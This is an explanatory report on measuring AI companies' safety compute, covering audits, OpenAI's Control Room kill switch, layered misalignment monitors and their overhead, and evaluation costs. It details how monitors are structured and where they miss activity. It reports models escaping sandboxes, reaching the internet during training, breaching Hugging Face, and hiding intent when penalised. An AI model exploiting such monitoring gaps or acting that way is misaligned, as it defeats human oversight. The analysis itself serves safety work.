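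Such a sample is much worse at measuring the size of an error. If 3 of the 30 projects were misclassified, the best estimate of *f* would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 27%. An auditor who found a problem would need to sample many more projects before correcting the published figure.

Sampling from the database also can't reveal jobs that are missing from it. To find those, an auditor could pick a chip and a time at random and ask which entry accounts for the chip's use then. The auditor could also compare the database with cloud bills and electricity records, since the company would find it hard to alter its suppliers' copies.

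All of this requires inside access to the company. AI Futures Project imagines auditors who work much like privileged employees and check, for instance, that compute reported as serving customers really does. It says interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for cheating were harsh. If Anthropic's plan to bring in outside evaluators goes ahead, it could be the first real test of whether outsiders can confirm a safety share.

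Outside reviewers may see more than they can publish. METR recently spent months investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, with deep access to the company. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and that METR said its public report lacks some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Compute allocation would probably be sensitive for similar reasons. If a company's research compute jumped from one fortnight to the next, competitors could guess that it had started a large training run. The public might therefore get an auditor's opinion that the percentages are right, without the records behind them.

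Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They worry mainly about errors from compute outside the company's own accounts and from mislabeled capabilities work. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error within about 6% even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. They reach this figure by argument, so it is less certain than the result of a trial audit would be.

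The 6% is unrelated to Anthropic's safety share, but it is large compared with such shares. Suppose it means 6 percentage points of all compute. If customer conversations later used in training count as capabilities work, the example company spends 66% of its compute on capabilities, and an auditor would know that the true figure was between 60% and 72%. That would be precise enough to enforce the kind of large cut Dean and Larsen have in mind. But the company's other research, reported as 4%, could be anywhere from zero to 10%. If the 6% is instead a proportion of the capabilities figure, the error is about 4 points, which is still as large as the whole other-research category.

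An audit accurate enough to enforce a slowdown might therefore still not show whether a company gives safety 3% or 6% of its compute. The problem would shrink if safety's share grew, since an error of 6 points matters much less when the reported share is 50%. Auditing the safety projects separately would also help, because there are fewer of them and an auditor could examine the largest ones individually instead of drawing a sample.

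### Penalties for a false figure

A company that publishes these numbers in a blog post risks little more than embarrassment if they are wrong. Dean and Larsen recommend starting instead with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a 2025 California law. The law requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and forbids materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, but Anthropic spends that much on compute roughly every 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company of its size.

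Dean and Larsen regard SB 53 as a starting point and want the figures reported where false ones carry real liability as soon as possible. This could be done through regulation with penalties large enough to matter, or through financial disclosure. Anthropic's prospectus already lets investors put bounds on how the company divides its compute bill. If it added a safety share, shareholders could sue over a false one, and the company's lawyers and accountants would presumably want to see the evidence before anyone signed.

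Even with liability, executives might lie, or employees might conceal work from them. Perhaps more commonly, people would adjust their behaviour to suit the measure without quite lying. A team whose budget depends on having safety projects will find safety benefits in what it already does, and each label may be defensible. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they are not doing certain things, such as having capabilities work done on other companies' chips. A specific denial is easier to prove false than a percentage. Dean and Larsen also expect a chief executive and board who could be liable for the figures to order thorough checks of their own.

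### Checks from outside the company

According to a United Nations brief (2025), the amount and allocation of compute are among the few aspects of AI development that outsiders can verify now or soon. Compute is measurable, and only a few companies have enough of it to develop the most advanced models. The brief adds that compute is contested, since some countries already restrict exports of key hardware, and that this would make it harder for governments to agree on who may inspect what.

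Verifying the amount of compute is the easier task. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, which let Epoch AI estimate how many chips it has within a reasonable range. An auditor could use the same approach to check whether a company's database covers everything it runs. This approach works less well for Anthropic, where the top of Epoch AI's range is about twice the bottom. A company of that size could leave 50,000 H100-equivalents, more than 4% of the median estimate, out of its accounts without anyone outside noticing.

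Cloud providers could narrow these ranges considerably, because they own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. They know how many chips each customer rents and how much electricity those chips draw. They can also often tell broadly what kind of work a customer is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data almost constantly. Running a finished model for users involves much less of this traffic, and demand rises and falls over the day.

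But a provider can't see what the training is for. A run that teaches a model to be honest about its mistakes looks much like one that teaches it to write better code, with the same chips, power use and traffic between machines. Provider records could therefore help to check total compute, and perhaps the split between training and serving customers, but auditors who can read the code and data would have to check the safety share.

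Verification is even harder between rival countries, since neither is likely to give the other's auditors the access that privileged employees have in its laboratories. Both would need technical methods to confirm what chips are doing without exposing the models, and engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of these. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing these methods faster so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements, even though they aren't sure that slowing AI down would be a good idea.

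Outsiders could also check a company's accounts against its results, but steady improvement in its models wouldn't prove that a reported large cut in capabilities research was false. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If a company halved its capabilities compute but learned to get twice as much out of each chip, its models would keep improving at the same rate and its accounts would still be honest.

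The same difficulty applies to safety. A rise in the safety share from 6% to 12% could reflect twice as much useful research, or a badly designed monitoring experiment that researchers had to rerun. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would show, among other things, whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety and whether human oversight can keep pace. Such metrics would complement a compute share because they measure what the research achieves.

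### OpenAI's Control Room as a source of records

Dean and Larsen's method depends on a complete log of jobs, and OpenAI already has part of one. On 9 November 2026, eight days before Dean and Larsen published their proposal, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs that appear dangerous. OpenAI needs to know that a job exists to stop it reliably, so the system also produces a log of jobs.

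*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how Control Room works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room. The job sends this ID with each request for model output to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitoring system has triggered a stop, Control Room denies permission and the job gets no more output. This can take up to 35 seconds because the engines briefly store recent permissions to cope with the number of requests.

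The most valuable feature for accounting is that a job without an ID gets no output, so busy researchers can't forget to register a job without noticing, as they can with an ordinary log. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. According to The Insider, this stricter mode already applied to research on frontier models when the system was announced, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

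The ID could also help with agents and mixed jobs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that it covers all the models and inference engines a job uses. OpenAI could therefore add up the inference compute for a whole experiment, even if one model wrote answers and another graded them. To follow chains of agents, OpenAI would also need to record which job started which, which seems a small addition because the system already gives every job an ID.

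The register would be less useful for measuring compute that doesn't generate output. A model in early training mainly reads text and adjusts its internal values, so a training experiment could run for weeks while making few requests to an inference engine. CIOL notes that a process may keep running without access to model output even after Control Room withdraws permission. An accountant would need chip-hours from the systems that schedule work on OpenAI's data centres, matched to the job IDs. Neither CIOL nor Raj describes Control Room as recording chip-hours.

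Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI serves its customers through separate infrastructure, which is more centralised and already has its own way to withdraw a model. The register therefore leaves out roughly half of the company's compute, if the 2025 split still holds, along with the classifiers that check customers' requests. That half may be easier to account for, since most of it has the same purpose.

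The records don't show whether a job is safety research, either. OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses agents, but a safety case is an argument that the company can run the job safely, so having one doesn't identify the job as safety research. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, an index of the company's safety publications, describes guidelines for safety cases in frontier training that cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. A project to make a model better at hacking would need a safety case just as much as a project to make it more honest, and the hacking project's safety case would probably be longer.

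OpenAI could fill this gap by asking researchers to state a job's purpose when they register it. They would answer before seeing the results, when they had less reason to choose the more flattering label. An auditor could later compare the answer with the code. These answers, together with chip-hours, would supply most of what Dean and Larsen's database needs for research.

For now, people outside OpenAI can't use any of these records. CIOL reports that the company hasn't released independent tests of Control Room, or said how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. An auditor would want all of this before relying on the register, and would also want to try starting a job without an ID.

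## How much compute does monitoring add to the work it watches?

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. The overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. OpenAI won't bill customers for it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026).

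### What the 20% covers

The figure is an overhead on the monitored work, not a share of everything OpenAI runs, so the monitors use about 17% of the compute for that work and its monitoring combined. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly relates the figure to the monitored workloads, but then describes it as "dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to policing other models. The monitors would use a sixth of a cluster that ran only monitored inference and the monitors themselves, and a smaller share of most clusters, which also run work that no monitor covers.

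In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) and evaluations whenever a model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol used tools. From 7 August, when the company decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it also monitored all other inference in which Astra used tools. These rules did not cover customers' ordinary conversations with older models or the early stage of training.

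The monitoring overhead applies only to the inference in a training run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, which is inference, and the company then adjusts the model according to how well it did. If the attempts used 60% of a run's compute, a 20% overhead on them would raise the run's total compute by 12%.

OpenAI didn't say how much of its total compute it monitors, so the cost to the company as a whole could be small or large:

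| Monitored inference, as a share of the company's original compute | Extra compute for the company | Monitors' share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 16.7% |

With compute spending of about $50 billion a year, the first row would put the cost of monitoring at around $1 billion.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, in a remark that thezvi quotes. This suggests that the 5% to 10% of compute that Mark Chen said had moved from training to safety may include monitoring. If so, adding monitoring compute to Chen's figure would count some chips twice. If OpenAI had moved 5% of all its compute and used all of it for monitors with a 20% overhead, those monitors could have covered inference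 that used a quarter of the company's compute.

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since August. By late October, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), it was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, most workloads for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, reports that monitoring also covers most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. The total compute used for monitoring has therefore probably risen a good deal, even if the overhead on each workload has stayed the same.

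### Four layers

Running a powerful model over everything an agent does would take a lot of compute. OpenAI instead uses four layers of monitoring to check most activity with little compute and investigate a small part of it thoroughly. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out the layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes what each one does.

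The layer that needs the least compute uses activation probes, very small classifiers that detect worrying patterns in a model's internal signals. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms. When a probe flags something, another AI model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

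If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's full history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and write and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI has one investigator for security incidents that may need someone to intervene and another for behaviour that alignment researchers may want to study. For sensitive workloads, a wider automated investigation then compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents to determine whether to alert a person.

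The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes didn't flag, because OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity.

Probes need so little compute because they use values the model has already computed. In a model that produces 10,000 internal values at the point where a probe is attached, the probe multiplies each value by a number and adds up the results, which takes about 20,000 operations per token. If the model itself uses 100 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training) for each token, it needs about 200 billion operations. One probe then adds a ten-millionth to the arithmetic, and a thousand probes add 0.01%.

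### Adding up the layers

The overhead of a layered system depends on how much traffic reaches each layer and how expensive the layer is. Let *f*<sub>*i*</sub> be the fraction of the original work that reaches layer *i*, and let *c*<sub>*i*</sub> be the cost of checking a piece of work at that layer, relative to the cost of doing the work. The overhead is

*m* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>*n*</sub>*c*<sub>*n*</sub>.

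Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Layer | Traffic that reaches it | Cost relative to the original work | Overhead it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Reviewer | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Investigator | 0.1% | 300% | 0.3% |
| Total | | | 1.9% |

The investigator uses three times as much compute as the work it investigates, but it adds little because it runs on only one case in a thousand. A fourth layer that used ten times as much compute as the original work and ran on one case in ten thousand would add 0.1%.

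Without the probes, all traffic would go to the reviewer, which would then add 15% instead of 1.5%, for a total of 15.3%. Nearly all of the saving in this example therefore comes from the 90% of traffic that the probes keep away from the reviewer.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic, as OpenAI does, gives up a little of this saving. In the example, sampling 5% of the unflagged 90% sends the reviewer another 4.5% of traffic, which raises the total added compute from 1.9% to about 2.6%. The sample uses almost seven times as much compute as the probes, but it can show the company some of what they miss. If the probes missed 20 serious cases in a month, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one. With 60 missed cases, the chance would be 95%.

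False alarms can also use a lot of compute. If the reviewer in the example sent one case in a hundred to the investigator instead of one in a thousand, the investigator alone would add 3%, more than the rest of the system.

OpenAI's 20% is much closer to the version without probes, which makes sense if much of the monitored compute belongs to workloads that run without them. If the reviewer added 15% on all traffic, and an investigator saw one case in 60 and used 300% of the compute of the work it checked, the total would be 20%. But many other combinations would give the same result, and OpenAI's real figures for each layer may be very different.

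The 20% figure may also be out of date. In August, OpenAI described a system whose first stage was activation classifiers that ran on every token the model produced. By the end of October, two of the most important kinds of traffic no longer passed through the classifiers. Sending more work straight to the reviewer would raise the overhead, while a reviewer that used less compute or fewer false alarms would lower it.

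### Reading is cheaper than writing

The chip time a reviewer needs depends on its size and on how much it reads and writes. Reading a token takes less time than writing one. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. When the model reads, the whole text is already there, so the chips can process many tokens each time they fetch the weights. When it writes, the chips can share each fetch among several users' requests, but writing still takes more time per token. This is one reason developers commonly charge several times as much for a token that a model writes as for one that it reads.

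Suppose an agent reads 40,000 tokens of files and web pages and writes 10,000 tokens, and reading a token takes a fifth as much compute as writing one. The agent's work then takes as much compute as writing 18,000 tokens. A monitor of the same size that reads all 50,000 tokens and writes a 200-token verdict uses as much as writing 10,200 tokens. The monitor therefore adds 57% to the agent's compute, almost all of it from reading.

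A smaller monitor needs fewer operations per token. If its compute falls in proportion to its size, a monitor a quarter of the agent's size adds 14% overhead, and one a tenth of the size adds 5.7%. Replacing a monitor the same size as the agent with one a tenth of the size would therefore cut the overhead by a factor of ten, with the monitor still reading the same amount of traffic.

A small monitor may not understand what a more capable agent is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that giving a weak monitor more compute to reason with made it better at monitoring a strong agent. The improvement was steeper when the monitor could also read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If the small monitor in the example wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 200-token verdict, its overhead would rise from 5.7% to 11%, which is still only a fifth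 of the full-sized monitor's overhead.

This gives companies a reason to keep spending more on monitors, at least for their riskiest work. It also means the value of the extra compute depends on whether agents continue to reason in readable text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that researchers don't yet understand well how effective many techniques are or what their limits are. So nobody can say with much confidence how much overhead would be enough.

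The compute needed for monitoring also depends on how often the monitor checks and how much it rereads each time. OpenAI's reviewer checks frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With a check every 30 minutes, an agent that works for four hours without a break would get eight checks. If each covered only the latest half hour, the reviewer would read the same amount of text as in a single check at the end. If each started again from the beginning, the reviewer would read 36 half-hour pieces instead of 8, or 4.5 times as much. A company can avoid most of the rereading by keeping the reviewer's processed version of the earlier text, but this takes up memory on the chips.

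Some of the compute used to improve monitoring isn't counted in the overhead. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that a developer could replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model matched the original's capabilities and was easier to monitor, but it used more inference compute. Suppose the original model needs 100 units of compute for a task, the smaller one needs 130, and monitoring adds 20% to each. The total rises from 120 units to 156. Only 6 of the 36 additional units count as monitoring, although the developer used all 36 to make monitoring work better.

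The same research improved monitoring by asking a model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them. Generating these answers takes more compute per token than the monitor uses to read, particularly if the monitored model is large. It would make sense to save such questions for the few cases that reach an investigator.

### Anthropic's classifiers for customers

Anthropic has greatly reduced the compute needed to check customers' requests for misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of the company's classifiers added 23.7% to inference compute. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds about 1%, by Anthropic's estimate.

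The name refers to a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit questions about the chemistry of household products and forbid instructions for making a chemical weapon. Anthropic had a language model use the list to write many example requests and answers, then trained the classifiers on them. When the rules change, the company can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

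In the first version, one classifier read each request and another read the answer as Claude wrote it. The second could stop an answer partway through, so it had to score the answer again after every token. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get around Claude's safety training, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of real customer traffic.

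The first version used a lot of compute because its classifiers examined everything in full. In the formula, *f* was 1, so the overhead was all the compute the classifiers needed. The newer system screens all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. It also uses probes that read Claude's internal signals, and combines their scores with those of a separate classifier. If the second stage still needed 23.7% as much compute as the work it checked, running it on about 4% of the traffic would add 1% to the total.

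Anthropic first improved the classifiers, then reduced the compute they use. It replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with a classifier that judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. The final layered system uses a fortieth of the compute needed to run that classifier on all traffic. If the estimated 1% overhead refers to the same traffic, running the classifier on all of it would have added around 40%, well above the 23.7% added by the original version.

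The number of mistaken refusals fell as well. The new system refuses about 500 customer requests per million (0.05%), compared with 3,800 additional refusals per million for the first version. Companies have a strong commercial reason to reduce mistaken refusals, since they annoy customers.

These results show that a large monitoring overhead can shrink within about a year while the monitoring improves. The safeguard classifiers in Dean and Larsen's example disclosure add 19% to the compute used for customer inference, which is close to the overhead of Anthropic's first version and far above that of its second.

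OpenAI's 20% could fall in the same way, but agents are harder to screen with little compute. Anthropic's classifiers check for a few defined kinds of dangerous content, usually in a fairly short exchange. A monitor for agents has to detect many kinds of misbehaviour, including some nobody has seen before, and the evidence may be spread over hours of work. A command to delete a folder could be routine cleanup or an attempt to hide something, depending on what the agent did earlier. Until OpenAI trusts its probes with frontier training runs, it has to use the reviewer on all the traffic from those runs.

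### Checking agents before they act

Anthropic checks each action its own agents propose before they take it, whereas OpenAI checks afterwards. Reuters reported a billion or more of these screening decisions for August, which is more than 370 a second. If all of them concerned the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform, each agent proposed an action about every 80 seconds on average.

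These figures count decisions rather than compute, but assumptions about token use and prices give a rough cost. If a model had to read 20,000 tokens for each decision, a billion decisions would require reading 20 trillion tokens in the month. At $1 per million tokens, this would cost $20 million, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate. At $5 per million, it would cost $100 million, or 3%. The real cost could easily be lower, since most actions are simple and the screening system might need to read only a few hundred tokens to approve them.

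Checking actions in advance slows an agent down. If each check took one second, an agent that acted every 80 seconds would work a little over 1% more slowly. The chips could work on other agents' requests during that second. The delay would matter more to an agent that made many quick decisions, and a ten-second check would slow even the average agent by an eighth.

OpenAI monitors training asynchronously, so training continues while the monitors work. NDTV Profit explains that OpenAI also leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags its behaviour, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI's earlier *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising models for bad intentions in their written reasoning failed to stop most of the misbehaviour and led them to conceal their intent.

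With asynchronous monitoring, an agent may already have done damage by the time the alert arrives. High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes. When a model in a training run found a way onto the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. An attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July had led OpenAI to widen its monitoring. When OpenAI replayed those agents' behaviour, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after they escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

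The September case is better evidence than the replay that the monitoring works, because it happened during live training. OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it already understood, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation. In the original incident, OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluations in which the attack began, so they used no compute there and couldn't have caught it. For companies with similar gaps, extending existing monitors to more workloads may be a better use of compute than making each check more thorough.

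### People, lost time and storage

Layered monitoring saves human labour as well as compute. Spending ten seconds on each of Anthropic's billion decisions would take people about 2.8 million hours a month, or more than 17,000 full-time employees. Spending five minutes on each of the 21,000 or so actions that the system blocked in August would occupy about 11 people. Many actions would take far longer than ten seconds to understand. OpenAI noted in its 2025 work on monitoring that a person can't practically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer.

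Alerts also interrupt work. When one of OpenAI's monitors identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company pages its safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Some critical alerts can now pause a workload automatically.

A false alarm on a large run could therefore be expensive. A two-hour pause in a run using 50,000 H100-equivalents at $1.95 an hour each would waste about $195,000 of computing time. Dean and Larsen's accounting method would record these hours as idle compute, so the company's safety share would not include them. The monitoring overhead wouldn't include them either.

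OpenAI also uses its models to continuously test the security of its research environment with simulated attacks. These tests protect against some of the same dangers as monitoring, but they aren't part of watching a workload, and their compute probably isn't in the 20%. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, so the compute for such tests could grow considerably.

Text is cheap to store. If the record of each of Anthropic's billion actions took up 20 kilobytes, a month of records would fill 20 terabytes and cost about $400 a month to keep, at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte. A model's internal signals take up much more space. With 10,000 values of two bytes each, the signals from one layer need 20,000 bytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. Keeping them for the same records would take 5,000 times as much storage and cost about $2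 million a month. This is a good reason to run probes while the model is working and save only their scores, although the company then can't apply a better probe to old activity.

OpenAI has adapted its system to monitor customers' agents for some external users of its most capable models. These customers will do much of the human review themselves, because OpenAI doesn't routinely pass their flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the system supports it, a flagged conversation pauses and the user receives information to review. Business customers can have the alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI might not bill customers for the monitors' compute.

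## How much compute do evaluations, safety training and alignment research need?

Testing a model on one of the large published tests for AI agents costs from a few dollars to about $10,000. That is very little for a company like Anthropic, which spends about $750 million a week on compute. But the cost multiplies quickly when a company sets longer tasks, repeats them and tests many versions of each model.

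### Evaluations

In an agent evaluation, a model gets a task, such as fixing a bug in a large program, and works on it with software tools until it finishes or runs out of budget. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). The 21,730 attempts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of that leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800.

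Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists what it costs to put one agent through various benchmarks, including some in which the agent has to train models of its own:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Works through general-assistant tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
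| RE-Bench | Works on seven research engineering problems | $140–$840 |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicates 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The ranges are wide because models differ in price and because the software that connects a model to its tools can make it use far more tokens. Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to test scored 40%, while another scored 42% for $171.

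Some published costs are also too high because they leave out a discount. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and developers charge much less for text that the chips have already processed and stored. The published cost of one 50-task run was $489.29, but *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated it with this discount and got $41.76.

A rough formula for the cost of a whole testing programme is

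*C* = *N* × *k* × *r* × *v* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of tasks, *k* the tokens used per attempt, *r* the attempts per task, *v* the number of model versions and *p* the price per token. Developers have reasons to raise *k*, *r* and *v* all at once.

Longer tasks take more tokens per attempt. According to *More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. These round numbers rise faster than AISI's fitted trend, in which a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens, so the figure for a week may be too high.

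A tester who sets a small token budget will underestimate what a model can do. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. Testers also have no obvious point at which to stop raising the budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although each tenfold increase eventually helped less than the one before.

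Running each task more than once matters because agents are unreliable. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Running every task in Kapoor and colleagues' study eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Safety testers need even more repetition because they are often looking for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction *q* of attempts, a tester needs about 3/*q* attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, that is about 30,000 attempts. These would cost $60,000 at $2 each, or $6 million if each were a long task costing $200.

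The number of versions tested depends on how often a company tests during development. Pythia, a family of 16 small research models, has 154 saved versions of each model, and Hugging Face notes that testing all of them could cost more than training the models did. For a frontier model that cost $50 million to $100 million to train, Hugging Face still describes the cost of evaluation as negligible. But companies now release models often. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that four companies released between 9 and 18 November. Small updates need testing too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an interim update to two existing models. OpenAI reported testing them for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), responses to mental health problems, false claims, deception and obedience to restrictions, among other things.

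### What developers run before a release

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI research ability, misuse, the model's behaviour as an agent and its alignment. A new model goes through tests in all these areas.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment). The model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company also tested whether the model could rediscover 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's main alignment test, one model puts another through simulated situations and a third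 scores what happens. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions for each model.

Together these come to about 5,900 sessions. If each used 5 million tokens, the total would be about $240,000, or roughly three minutes of Anthropic's compute spending. This uses the $8 per million tokens that the company charges customers for text Mythos 5.2 reads. Running everything three times on each of 20 versions would cost $14 million, or about three hours of spending. The token count is a guess, but even if the sessions used five times as many tokens, all this testing would cost about $70 million, less than a tenth of Anthropic's weekly compute spending.

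Week-long tasks could change this. Suppose a company built 1,000 of them, each needing a billion tokens, and ran them eight times on each of 20 versions. That would take 160 trillion tokens, which at $8 per million would cost $1.28 billion, about 13% of what Anthropic spends in a quarter. At the $0.20 per million that Anthropic charges for text it has already processed, the same tokens would cost $32 million. The actual cost would fall in between, since agents mostly reread old text but also write new text, which costs more. So evaluations could become a sizeable part of a company's compute, but only with far more long tasks than any of these benchmarks contain, and people would have to design and check each one.

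Testers can avoid using some of this compute. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 on older benchmarks of short questions while ranking models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead stops an attempt once its outcome is predictable. This matters when a single pass through one software benchmark can cost more than $2,200 and a team may need dozens of passes.

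Other tests mainly use people's time. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes results from trials in which experts worked with the model on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Each scenario had 16 participants with a limit of 16 hours each, so the trials could have taken up to 512 hours of expert time. Automated audits also take a lot of work. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, the part that used its auditing agent was the most labour-intensive.

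### Safety training

A developer can train a model to be safe by showing it examples of good answers, by having people or other models choose the better of two answers, or by giving it practice tasks that reward good behaviour. These tasks are often part of the same reinforcement-learning run as thousands of others that teach coding or mathematics, so there is no separate figure for the compute they use. Counting the tasks wouldn't give a reliable estimate of their share, since a coding task may use a hundred times as many tokens as an alignment task.

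Some changes to ordinary training also make models safer. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The company found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in newer models, and suspected that updates to both its reinforcement-learning tasks and its alignment tasks were responsible. If an engineer fixes a coding task that the model could pass by cheating, the model probably learns to code better and cheat less, and the fix uses almost no extra compute.

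Published figures for safety training are mostly counts of examples. Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, used more than 1.4 million human comparisons between answers, and the later open model Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000. Both totals include data for training the models to be helpful, so the safety part was smaller.

Anthropic has given one clue about how much compute its own safety training uses. In an experiment described below, Claude found a way to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic calls "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production alignment procedure. If this refers to the number of examples, the production procedure uses about 36 million. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 72 billion tokens, or 0.4% of a main training run on 20 trillion tokens. If the model made 16 attempts at each example and learned from all of them,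 the figure would be about 6%, plus the compute for generating the attempts. The example length and the size of the main run are assumptions, so this estimate shows only that safety training could plausibly take from a fraction of a percent to several percent of a training run.

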